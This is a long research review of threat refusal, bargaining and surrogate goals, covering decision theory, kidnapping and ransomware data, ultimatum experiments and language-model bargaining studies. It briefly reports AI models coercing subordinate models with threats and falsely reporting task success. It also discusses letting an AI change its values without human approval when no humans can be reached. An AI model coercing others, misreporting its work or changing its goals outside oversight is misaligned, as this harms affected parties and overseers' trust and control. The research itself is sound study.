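One reader objected that defenders of logical decision theory claim only that it does best in "fair" problems, where payoffs depend on what an agent chooses and not on how it reaches the choice. An opponent who gives $9 to natural rocks but not to manufactured ones makes the problem unfair. The post's author replied that it would be strange to exclude games against a follower of logical decision theory when evaluating that theory. Another reader said that a rock has no preferences and so gains nothing from $9, but an agent who painted the rock and left it there is a threatener like any other.

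The acceptance rule falls under the second case. An agent using it would average about 56 cents against the $9 rock, while a $1 rock would get the full dollar. The agent gives up the other 44 cents to discourage people from leaving painted rocks around. That is worthwhile if enough people would otherwise do so, and a waste if the rocks are natural. The proof rules out a general theorem that refusal, or any other policy, does best against every opponent, but it doesn't show that refusal is a bad policy.

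### A threatener who punishes rocks

Yudkowsky uses his Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma to argue for refusing threats. Each player can cooperate, defect or press a button marked Nuke, which gives both players −100. The players may be programs that can read each other's code, or politicians with a record of keeping their word. One player can threaten to press the button unless the other cooperates, while intending to defect himself. He would have no reason to press it against a rock that always defects, so he would only set up the threat because he predicted that his opponent would respond to it. Yudkowsky therefore wants agents to respond to offers of trade but not to threats. He allows one exception, for an opponent who is willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

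*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a May 2025 post, considers a threatener who has a good reason to carry out his threat even against a "rock", a player who never gives in. He occasionally nukes a rock so that his other victims can see that becoming one won't save them. In effect, he has changed the game into Chicken and become a rock himself, always holding course. The post raises the question of whether logical decision theory would still recommend that the target refuse.

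Whether refusal stops threats depends partly on how many targets refuse. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, the threatener gets 5 if he defects while his victim cooperates, and 2 if both defect. He therefore gains 3 from each victim who yields and loses 102 on each rock he nukes. One refusal cancels the gains from 34 victims, so his policy leaves him worse off once more than one target in 35 refuses. As in Chicken, a small minority of committed refusers would be enough to make the threats unprofitable, if the threatener knew about them before he bound himself.

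However, if the threatener will not change his policy, a single target gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by refusing. Her refusal helps only other people, and only if enough others refuse as well. An agent that follows logical decision theory would consider the other targets who reason as it does, and might refuse because it expects them all to refuse too. It would then have to estimate how many such targets there are.

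### What might favour one side

The reply under Samin's post that raised the symmetry objection mentions that the no-threat outcome might prevail because targets cooperate. Targets have a common interest in refusing, because each refusal makes it less profitable to threaten any of them. Threateners have less reason to help each other. They benefit from each other's reputation for carrying out threats, but they compete for victims, and a victim who has paid one has less left for the next.

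A wider range of agents will accept fair demands than aggressive ones. DiGiovanni adds that evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical ideas of fairness, so an agent that demands half will usually find others willing to agree. An agent that demands nine tenths will get into many more fights. If it expects to meet many opponents who resist unfair demands, it has reason to give up bullying, even if it cares only about consequences.

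The threatener may also have an advantage because he has little to lose. If a crash meant a loss of only 10 for one driver instead of 100, she would prefer holding course to swerving whenever she thought the other driver was more than 64% likely to swerve. DiGiovanni suspects that some AI systems may have values extreme enough to make conflict seem much less bad to them, and notes that the range of possible minds is large. A threatener may also have good reason to expect the target to give in. For example, most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative. Kidnapping is still rare in most countries, but more because of the police than because families refuse to pay, and agents with no authority above them could not rely on the same protection.

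These considerations conflict, and nobody has measured their relative strength. The reply's author thought that Yudkowsky must either consider the considerations against threats very strong or be confident that superintelligent agents will find a solution, but found neither view convincing.

### The missing derivation

A formal version of logical decision theory might show which agents' decisions are linked, and so whether targets would refuse together or threateners would adapt, but *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* calls the theory "still a bit underspecified". Samin said he would be moderately surprised if updateless or functional decision theory favoured a policy other than his. One reader asked for a derivation in 2024, but the later work discussed here, including work from 2025 and 2026, doesn't provide it. Functional decision theory needs an account of how an agent's decision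 is linked to other people's before it can recommend anything, so it can't establish that a particular threatener will respond to the target's policy.

Researchers were still working on the problem in April 2026, when the Center on Long-Term Risk published *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. The Center studies how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AI systems. It expects that credible commitments could help such systems cooperate, since each could promise to cooperate only if the other had made the same promise. But it warns that the ability to make credible commitments could also let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

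## What happened when people and AI systems yielded or refused

Refusal can stop threats only if threateners notice it and plan accordingly. For decades, some governments have refused to pay kidnappers. Companies regularly decide whether to pay hackers, and experimenters have watched thousands of people accept or turn down bad offers. Records of these decisions give some evidence on whether yielding brings more threats and refusing brings fewer.

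### Kidnapping

The United States has said since the 1970s that it will not make concessions to terrorists who take hostages. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, modelled the conditions under which such a pledge works. Kidnappers decide whether to attempt an abduction, which may fail before they have secured a hostage. If it succeeds, the government decides whether to concede. In simplified form, the kidnappers make the attempt if

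(1 − θ)[pm + (1 − p)n] > θc.

Here θ is the chance that the attempt fails, and c is what they lose if it does. They think the government will concede with probability p, in which case they gain m. If it refuses, they still gain n, for example from publicity.

Suppose one attempt in five fails, and the kidnappers lose 4 when they fail and gain 10 from a concession. Kidnappers who get nothing from a refusal will go ahead only if they think the government is more than 10% likely to concede, so the pledge deters them even if they slightly doubt it. But if the publicity is worth 2 to them, they will go ahead even when they are certain that the government will refuse.

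The government may also break its pledge not to concede, which it makes before it knows who the hostages will be. Conceding damages its reputation, but refusing may be worse for the government if the hostage is important enough. Kidnappers who foresee this have a reason to look for such a hostage. In the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly refused to bargain with terrorists while secretly selling arms to Iran, partly to free Americans held in Lebanon.

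Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, examined whether concessions lead to more abductions. They sorted countries into three groups by how often each conceded, then fitted a statistical model in which the rate of kidnapping can change abruptly. They estimated that between 2001 and 2013 kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the estimates were 26% to 57%.

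Two other studies cast doubt on the value of refusing. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017), a report for the think tank New America, examined 1,185 Westerners kidnapped since 2001. Jihadist groups had freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries, several of which were widely believed to pay, but only 25% of their American hostages. The report found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018), a report for the research organization RAND, also found little convincing evidence that the policy deters kidnappings.

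These findings can all be true. Suppose kidnappers seize foreigners without knowing their nationalities, and four hostages in ten come from countries that pay $2 million each. A hostage is then worth $800,000 on average, and an American is as likely to be kidnapped as any other foreigner. If one of those four hostages came from a country that stopped paying, the average would fall to $600,000. Travellers from every country would benefit from the lower average, but only that country's hostages would suffer the consequences of its refusal. Payments could therefore encourage kidnapping in general even if no country could protect its own citizens by refusing.

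### Why the kidnapping data can't settle the question

The data record only the kidnappings that happened, not the ones that refusal prevented. They also don't show how likely each person was to be taken. If 1,000 Americans and 100 Spaniards work in a region and kidnappers take five of each, a Spaniard is ten times as likely to be taken. This might be because Spain pays ransoms, or because the Americans live in guarded compounds. To compare national policies, researchers would need to know how many citizens of each country were within the kidnappers' reach and how well protected they were.

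The survival figures have a similar problem. If deterrence worked on kidnappers who only wanted money, the Americans still taken would more often be held by groups that wanted publicity or revenge. A larger share of them would then die, even if paying would not have saved them. The gap between 81% and 25% is too large to ignore, but it doesn't measure how much a different policy would have improved each hostage's chance of survival.

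The link between concessions and later kidnappings may have another explanation. A group that controls territory can hide hostages for months, which helps it win concessions and carry out more abductions. Governments also face more pressure to concede when kidnappings are already increasing. Because governments often deny having paid, researchers may misclassify some concessions as refusals. The statistical model can show that kidnappings increased after successful negotiations, but it cannot rule out a common cause.

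### Ransomware

Ransomware attackers lock and often copy a victim's files, then demand money to restore them or keep them private. These attacks are far more common than political kidnappings, and many victims refuse to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers for victims, reported that 85% of the victims it handled paid in early 2019, but only 23% did in the third quarter of 2025. These percentages cover only its own cases, so the share among all victims may be quite different.

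Official US figures show that ransomware payments fell from 2023 to 2024 without a matching fall in attacks. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, 2025) lists 1,512 incidents in 2023 and 1,476 in 2024. Reported payments fell by about a third, from $1.1 billion to $734 million. Over the same period, ransomware complaints to the FBI rose from 2,825 to 3,156.

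This doesn't show that refusal fails to deter attackers. The Treasury's figures come from financial institutions, which are more likely to notice an attack when someone pays, and many victims never report the attack to the FBI. Police also disrupted two of the largest ransomware gangs in the winter of 2023–24, which may have reduced payments even if victims were no more determined to refuse.

The attackers' costs may also explain why attacks have continued. Withholding a key or publishing stolen files costs an attacker almost nothing, so under the acceptance rule victims would have to refuse almost every time to keep demands unprofitable. A payment rate of 23% is far above that limit. If the average ransom stayed the same, a gang whose victims used to pay 85% of the time could make up for the fall to 23% by attacking 3.7 times as many victims. If extra attacks are cheap, partial refusal could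 even lead to more of them.

Some governments want to commit victims to refusing ransom demands. North Carolina barred its public agencies from paying in 2021, and Florida followed in 2022. In July 2025 the British government announced that it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and would require other businesses to report any intention to pay. Australia chose disclosure over a ban, and since May 2025 has required businesses above a certain size to report a ransom payment within 72 hours.

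A ban on ransom payments by public bodies makes their refusal easier to believe, as the old English law against paying tribute to pirates did. However, it may not deter attackers who break into any poorly protected network and learn only later that it belongs to a hospital. Those who do know may move on to private companies, which can still pay. A fall in attacks on public bodies would then benefit those bodies, but it would not show that the total number of attacks had fallen.

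### What people refuse in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can see both the offers people accept and those they refuse. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled results from many countries. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders refused about 16% of offers. The refusal rate is low partly because proposers make few low offers.

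Responders also consider what else the proposer could have offered. In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers choose between a split of 8 for themselves and 2 for the responder and one alternative. 44% of responders refused the 2 when the alternative was an even split, but only 9% did when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10. The money at stake was the same in both cases, so the responders were judging the proposer's choice against a baseline set by the alternative.

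People are less willing to refuse an unfair offer when refusing would cost them more money. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen and colleagues (2011) ran the game in India with sums ranging from trivial to several months' income, and rejections almost disappeared at the highest stakes. Under the acceptance rule, the safe chance of accepting 10% of the money is the same whether the total is $10 or $10,000. If people yield more often as the total rises, a demander who knows this should save his unfair demands for large sums.

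### Do stated threats become credible?

The usual ultimatum experiment has no messages, so it can't show whether announcing a refusal makes any difference. Dufwenberg, Li and Smith tested this with 294 participants in *Credible Threats*, a draft dated February 2025. The first player could share $20 on terms that favoured the second player, or grab $10 more for herself. If she grabbed, the second player could accept what was left or punish her by leaving them both with nothing. In half of the 16 sessions, the second player could send a message of up to 140 characters before the first player chose.

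The experiment also tested a theory of anger, in which a player is frustrated by the gap between what he expected and the most he can still get, and frustration makes him want to hurt the other player. His payoff is his own money minus θ × his frustration × the other player's money, where θ measures how prone he is to anger. Suppose the second player gets $11 if the first player shares, and $1 if she grabs and keeps $19. If he expected her to share and she grabs, his frustration is 10. Accepting is then worth 1 − 190θ to him, and punishing, which leaves both with nothing, is worth 0, so he punishes if θ is greater than 1/190. If he expected her to grab, he is not frustrated and accepts the $1.

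A threat becomes more credible in this theory because a second player who thinks that the first believes him expects her to share.

The participants played 20 rounds, with a new random partner each time. The table shows the five simpler versions of the game. The third column gives the punishment rate above which grabbing becomes unprofitable for the first player.

| Sharing gives (first, second) | Grabbing gives, if accepted | Punishment needed to deter | Punished, no messages | Punished, with messages | Shared, no messages | Shared, with messages |
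|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9, $11 | $19, $1 | 53% | 65% | 50% | 68% | 85% |
| $8, $12 | $18, $2 | 56% | 48% | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| $7, $13 | $17, $3 | 59% | 38% | 31% | 35% | 63% |
| $6, $14 | $16, $4 | 63% | 23% | 24% | 14% | 35% |
| $5, $15 | $15, $5 | 67% | 8% | 20% | 8% | 25% |

Messages made first players share more often in every version, and most of the effect came from threats. First players shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% of the time after any other message. A longer version required the first player to grab twice and let the second player send a message in between. Of the first players who had grabbed once, 55% backed down after a threat, compared with 34% after another message.

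The second players also carried out many of their threats. In the simpler games, they punished 43% of grabs that followed a threat and 18% of those that followed another message. But 43% is below the rate needed to deter a first player who only wants money. Punishment was frequent enough to make grabbing unprofitable in only one case, the first version played without messages.

First players seem to have shared because they overestimated the risk of punishment. When messages were allowed in the simpler games, first players put the chance of punishment at 60% on average, while second players said they planned to punish 45% of the time. The threats were therefore partly credible and partly a successful bluff. Second players accepted more often than the acceptance rule prescribes, but first players didn't know it.

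Both the fairness of the demand and the cost of punishing changed from one version to the next. In the first version, the second player was defending a nearly even split and gave up only $1 by punishing. In the last, he was demanding three quarters of the money and gave up $5 by punishing. First players shared far more often in the first version, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of this was due to the fairer demand and how much to the threat being cheaper to carry out.

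### Was it anger?

The second players chose whether to threaten, so those who did may already have been more willing to punish. People who said in a survey after the game that they were willing to punish unfair treatment had sent more threats. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing each person's behaviour across rounds. People were still more likely to punish in rounds when they had made a threat, but they may have made threats in the rounds when they already felt more determined.

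Other results fit the anger theory better. Second players who had expected the first player to share were more likely to punish her for grabbing. That expectation wouldn't matter to a player who cared only about money, or only about how fairly it was divided. Second players who reported more anger also punished more often, but they reported it after the experiment, when they could have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

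The experiment has the same selection problem as the kidnapping data, because second players can punish only first players who grab. Threats may have stopped the first players who were easiest to deter, leaving a different group of people and games. So although the overall punishment rate was about 30% with or without messages, messages may still have affected punishment. The researchers avoided this problem by asking second players in advance what they planned to do. In the simpler games, planned punishment rose from 38% without messages to 45% with them. Researchers can't correct the kidnapping data this way, because they can't get reliable plans from governments for kidnappings that never happened.

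The experiment also gives some evidence about how threateners and targets learn. When second players could send messages, their rate of threats rose over roughly the first ten rounds and then levelled off. Across all sessions, the share of games that ended with sharing rose from 41% in the first five rounds to 60% in the last five. We would expect both trends if players learned that threats worked and that grabbing was risky. But each player met a series of strangers, so no one could build a reputation. There was also no comparison group in which first players always ignored threats, so the rise in threats might have happened anyway as players got used to the game.

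Allowing messages raised the earnings of second players, who made the threats, and lowered those of first players. Joint earnings rose by $1.05 per game because more games ended in sharing and fewer in mutual loss. A policy that deters grabbing can therefore reduce mutual losses while lowering the earnings of the person deterred.

### Language models as proposers and responders

Researchers have begun to run similar games with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models in the Ultimatum Game with totals from $10 to $10,000. They asked each model how much it would propose and, separately, the lowest share it would accept. The model acted for itself in some versions and advised a person in others, and its opponent was either a person or another AI. They repeated each combination about 50 times, starting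 afresh each time. The table averages the results over all versions.

| Model | Average share offered | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the purely self-interested player of standard theory. A proposer who knew its answers could expect it to accept a few cents out of $10. Mistral usually accepted only about half or more, but its answers varied widely, so to a proposer its refusals of low offers were effectively random. The acceptance rule requires a responder to set its chance of refusal so that a particular demand is unprofitable, and Mistral had not done this.

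Higher stakes made some models more willing to yield, as they did with people. On the fitted trend, the DeepSeek model's minimum fell from about 24% of $10 to about 4% of $10,000, and Gemma's fell from about 20% to 3%. GPT-5 mini's stayed near zero throughout.

Three of the models yielded heavily as proposers, at least in some versions, before anyone threatened them. Llama 3.3 gave away more than 90% of $10 when it acted for itself against another AI, but suggested offering only about 20% when advising a person. In one run, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving away $9 to improve the chance of acceptance. Many of the models' explanations described refusal as the main thing to avoid. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite causes this, but they did not compare models with and without that training. They also caution that a model's explanation may not reveal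 how it reached its offer.

The responder results show the minimum each model said it would accept, since no model had to turn down an actual offer. A model whose stated minimum is 40% might still accept 30% when the alternative is nothing. Each model was also asked for a single threshold, so it could not give a rule that accepts low offers some of the time. Five of the six models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the results may not hold for larger systems.

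A comparison with the Dictator Game, in which the recipient can't refuse, tests more directly whether models respond to the possibility of refusal. Romano and Tonguc, of Binghamton University, ran both games with ten leading models, and only five offered more when the other player could refuse. The other five either ignored the risk of refusal or already offered enough to make it unlikely. Four models were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less generous, and the other four varied with the stakes.

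A policy of refusal can't deter a proposer that offers the same amount whether or not the responder can refuse. But a low offer in these games only loosely resembles extortion, and the models had no chance to learn from repeated refusals.

### Model agents that threaten and bargain

Instructions can determine whether a model yields. In the default prompt for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), the experimenters told the model always to give in to highly effective threats and to ignore empty or silly ones. A high rate of yielding under this prompt would show that the model can recognize a serious threat and follow instructions, but not that it would yield without being told to. Karbing, Torr and Hammond address recognition in *How LLMs Distinguish Threats from Offers* (listed as forthcoming in 2026), a study of how model agents reason about both.

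*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), from Compassion in Machine Learning, looks at the threatener's side. It describes a test in which a manager model deals with a subordinate model that refuses a task. Results differed by developer, and Anthropic's models neither made threats nor falsely reported success. Because every test begins with a refusal, the results don't show whether expecting one would have stopped the manager from making the demand.

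*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that when two AI assistants negotiated over a meeting time, talks that ended without a deal largely offset the gains from coercion.

Agents can also end up with nothing when neither makes a threat. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of models buy from a shared stock of resources. If their combined purchases exceeded the supply, neither got anything for that round, much as in a bargain where the two demands exceed the total. This happened in 24.7% of rounds when the models' interests conflicted most and in 6.9% when their best plans were fully compatible.

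Pairs of identical models did not avoid these losses. Where interests conflicted most, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 overdrew the stock in 30% of rounds and two copies of GPT-5 mini in 23%, but a mixed pair did so in only 11%. Being copies helps agents coordinate only if each can predict what the other will do and act on that prediction.

Pairs of identical models with strongly conflicting interests failed in about 78% of rounds when they could not exchange messages and about 30% when they could. Yao and colleagues traced many of the remaining failures to models that stuck to early proposals or lost track of what they had agreed. After a failed round, the pair earned something in the next one 83% of the time. They could recover because they lost only that round's earnings, whereas a hostage's family or a driver in Chicken may not get another chance.

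## Making a carried-out threat harmless

A target who follows the acceptance rule must sometimes refuse, and a threatener who carries out his threat then does the full harm. Another approach keeps the target's chance of refusing the same but changes what the threatener destroys when she refuses.

### Burning $100 instead of spending it

Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business. Alice, a competitor, tells the agent that she will spend $100 on hostile advertising unless Bob leaves the local market. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* uses this example to explain surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an added goal, harmless to its owner when frustrated, at which threats can be aimed in place of what the owner cares about. It works as follows:

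1. Bob picks an event that would cost Alice as much as the advertising but would not hurt him, such as Alice burning $100 of her own money.
2. Before Alice makes any threat, he makes his agent care as much about preventing the burning as about preventing the advertising, and he lets Alice verify this.
3. Alice can now threaten to burn the money, and the agent yields exactly as often as it would have yielded to a threat of advertising.
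4. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

The table assumes that leaving the market would cost Bob $200 and bring Alice $200, and that the advertising would cost Bob $500.

| What happens | Alice, threatening ads | Bob, facing ads | Alice, threatening to burn | Bob, facing burning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent yields | +$200 | −$200 | +$200 | −$200 |
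| The agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat | −$100 | −$500 | −$100 | $0 |
| Average if the agent yields 60% of the time | +$80 | −$320 | +$80 | −$120 |

Alice's prospects are the same either way, while Bob's worst case improves from −$500 to −$200. Bob would now rather have the money burned than leave the market, so he may be tempted to have his agent refuse every threat to burn it. But Alice would then go back to threatening him with ads. The surrogate protects Bob only as long as his agent treats burning the money as a $500 loss, even though it does him no harm.

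If the agent yields 60% of the time, Alice still gains $80 on average by making a threat. Bob can remove this incentive by combining the surrogate with the acceptance rule, which here allows the agent to yield just under a third of the time. Following the rule would cost him about $400 per threat without the surrogate, but only about $67 with it.

If the agent treats the two threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer burning. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to threats of advertising, but he would then suffer more advertising from anyone who overlooked the surrogate. The agent could instead respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat of $100 in ads. If the agent yields 60% of the time, this makes burning worth 40 cents more to Alice. DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that the agent need not acquire a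 new preference, as long as it responds to threats as though it had.

### Choosing the surrogate

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann named it and published the first account in 2017, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. His example is an agent who fears death threats and makes herself strongly want no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist. Such spheres almost never occur, so the new goal doesn't distract her from her others. Bob's agent, by contrast, might waste his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. It could avoid this by caring about burned money only when someone burns it to carry out a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade.

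A threatener who wants to apply more pressure might threaten both to make the sphere and to kill the agent. Baumann suggests making the agent dislike larger spheres more, so that the threatener can do so by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead.

He also thinks the surrogate should leave threats as attractive as they were before. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish people for adopting surrogates by targeting what those people originally cared about. If it made them more attractive, extortion would increase. Suppose hostile ads also exposed Alice to a lawsuit with an expected cost of another $100. Her threat would then cost $200 to carry out, and the acceptance rule would let Bob's agent yield just under half the time. If the agent yielded as often to a threat to burn only $100, Alice would gain about $50 on average from each threat. For her prospects to stay the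 same, the surrogate threat would have to be to burn $200.

However, Bob may not know what the advertising would cost a particular threatener. Baumann lists such private information among the main obstacles in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, and models a threatener who alone knows what each threat would cost to carry out in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). For example, a newspaper owner who can run the ads for $20 would rather threaten to do that than to burn $100. If Bob's agent treated threats to burn $20 as equivalent, the newspaper owner might switch to them, but so would Alice. Even if the agent yielded only a third of the time, she would gain about $53 per threat.

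Surrogates can also fail when several people care about the same thing. A threatener who wants to pressure a whole family may still prefer a death threat, which frightens all of them, because a platinum sphere frightens only the person who chose it as a surrogate. The relatives could all choose the same surrogate, but they would have to coordinate, and some might prefer a less common one that attracted fewer threats.

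### Will the threatener believe it?

Alice bases her threat on what she believes Bob's agent cares about. If she thinks the surrogate is a trick, she will threaten Bob with ads. As long as the agent still responds to those threats as before, Bob is no worse off than without the surrogate.

Keeping the surrogate in place is harder. An agent that cares about platinum spheres has a reason to hide this, because others can use the spheres against it only if they know it cares about them. It may also want to remove the goal, or protect the spheres with a second surrogate. Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea and concluded that it fails for this reason. Baumann thinks the agent could also be made to care about keeping its new goals. An updateless agent might not need to change its goals, since it could follow a policy of taking threats against the surrogate seriously.

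An AI agent may be able to prove what its goals are more easily than a person can, for example by letting the threatener simulate it. But Bob must also give up the power to overrule his agent. If he can step in whenever someone threatens to burn money, Alice has no reason to make that threat. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. These could help when the parties cannot inspect each other's agents beforehand, provided that breaking a promise leaves the promiser worse off.

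### Improving the outcome without predicting it

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a term that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, write it as a function f that takes the strategies p that the agents would have used and returns new ones. If U is the list of their payoffs, then

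U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p,

and at least one agent does strictly better for some p.

Agents can make a carried-out threat harmless without agreeing on a fair split or on who would win a fight. For example, two countries could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate a war and honour the result. Each can make the same demands and be just as confident of winning, but nobody dies. DiGiovanni plans to discuss single combat as a historical precedent, but acknowledges that the comparison has important limits.

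*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which each player either dares or swerves. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. He would never concede on his own, because he always gets more by swerving. If each player expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects to get 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each of them only 3 on average, so both would reject it.

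The players could instead each write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper and reveal the slips together, after binding themselves to carry out the actions in the last column. Each pair of payoffs lists the first player's payoff first.

| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | New payoffs | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Draw lots: both dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
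| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays him 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays him 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays him 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. In both games, a player should dare if he thinks the probability that the other will dare is less than 1/6. The players therefore have no reason to write anything but what they would have done in the original game, and neither loses, whatever the other writes. This assumes that people play games with the same structure the same way.

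The method doesn't work in the earlier version of Chicken, where a driver who holds course against one who swerves gets 5 and the other gets −1. The two outcomes where only one driver swerves already have the highest joint total, so neither driver can get more there unless the other gets less. Any rescaling that preserved the game's structure would have to leave 5 and −1 unchanged for both drivers, so it would also leave the crash at −100. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside party, who buys a contract whose value depends on what the players write. This makes improvements possible in almost every game except those where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

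Oesterheld has also pointed out that the argument for adopting these improvements is incomplete, because a safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than a particular default but may be worse for one party than some other strategy. For example, Bob does better with the surrogate than with an ordinary agent, but he might do better still with an agent that Alice knows will never yield.

### When each side has its own reason to take part

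An agent may decline an improvement that would benefit everyone, as Clippy did, because it expects the other side to demand more. DiGiovanni and his co-authors examine this problem for agents that submit programs able to read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If both programs allow renegotiation and their defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, they search for one that is better for both agents.

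In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their clients. The first slot is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 to the first client and 3 to the second, and the third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants fail to agree, both clients get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its client's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. If both do, renegotiation could then move the meeting to the third slot.

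However, the assistants might also disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and his co-authors therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other's program. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks one outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the defaults stand.

Their main theorem concerns each player's worst payoff among efficient outcomes, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. This worst efficient payoff is roughly what a player would get by conceding everything. Any program that might leave its user with less can be extended so that the user expects to do at least as well as with the original. The extended program also accepts fall-back outcomes that give the other player no more than he would have got anyway or his own worst efficient payoff, whichever is higher. If both players use extended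 programs, each gets at least his worst efficient payoff.

Each client in the scheduling example is guaranteed 1, and each driver in the earlier version of Chicken is guaranteed −1 instead of risking −100. The guarantee is well below the 2 that each would get from a coin toss. The paper proves that it cannot be raised in general, because some beliefs will always leave the players with no more than the minimum.

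The theorem doesn't require the players to predict each other correctly, but it makes other strong assumptions:

- The programs can read each other exactly, including how each would have responded to a different program.
- The players submit their programs independently, so neither can influence the other by committing first.
- Each is certain that the other will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate or for adding the fall-back outcomes.
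- When two programs have the same expected payoff, a player chooses the one that accepts more outcomes.

### Cheaper failure and bolder demands

The assumption about punishment matters because people have a reason to demand more when failure is less harmful. If a crash in Chicken left each driver with −1 instead of −100, holding course would never be worse than swerving, and would be better whenever the other driver swerved. Both drivers would hold course and get −1, even if they would otherwise have tossed a coin and got 2 each.

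The drivers can avoid this if each offers the softer crash only to someone who would have made the same demand without the offer. A driver who became bolder because of the offer would then lose it. But DiGiovanni acknowledges in the agenda that the main algorithm in the 2024 paper offers its fall-back unconditionally and needs to be reworked. Agents might also be harder on anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements, without checking the terms of each offer. The theorem may still be correct, but people have less reason to hold the beliefs it requires.

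DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways to require an agent's demands to stay the same. Under *participation independence*, the agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would not take part. Researchers haven't settled which condition a cautious partner should insist on.

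Surrogate goals may make it easier to keep demands unchanged if Bob adopts one before he makes any other bargaining decisions, because the agent that then decides what to demand will treat a carried-out threat as a real loss. If Bob instead sets the demands himself, knowing that Alice can only burn her own money, he may take risks he would otherwise have avoided. Alice would then meet more refusals and might go back to threatening what Bob really cares about.

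### The 2026 research agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or earlier AI systems could rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests letting the system adopt one without approval when it cannot reach any humans.

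The work has three parts. In the first, researchers will test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or misunderstand how such improvements work. They plan to begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents. In the second, theoretical part, they will study when agents would choose to take part, whether the 2024 result still holds if one side can commit first, and whether a surrogate goal would make it unnecessary to verify what an agent would have done in other circumstances. The Center also wants to persuade AI companies to keep safe Pareto improvements possible where this takes little effort. In the third part, researchers will prepare for AI systems to do some of the research, although DiGiovanni has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

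The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page describes a later 2026 post on why an agent might still opt out. Besides higher demands and disagreement over which improvement to use, the post considers whether an agent might opt out to signal aggressiveness.

### Trying surrogate goals on language models

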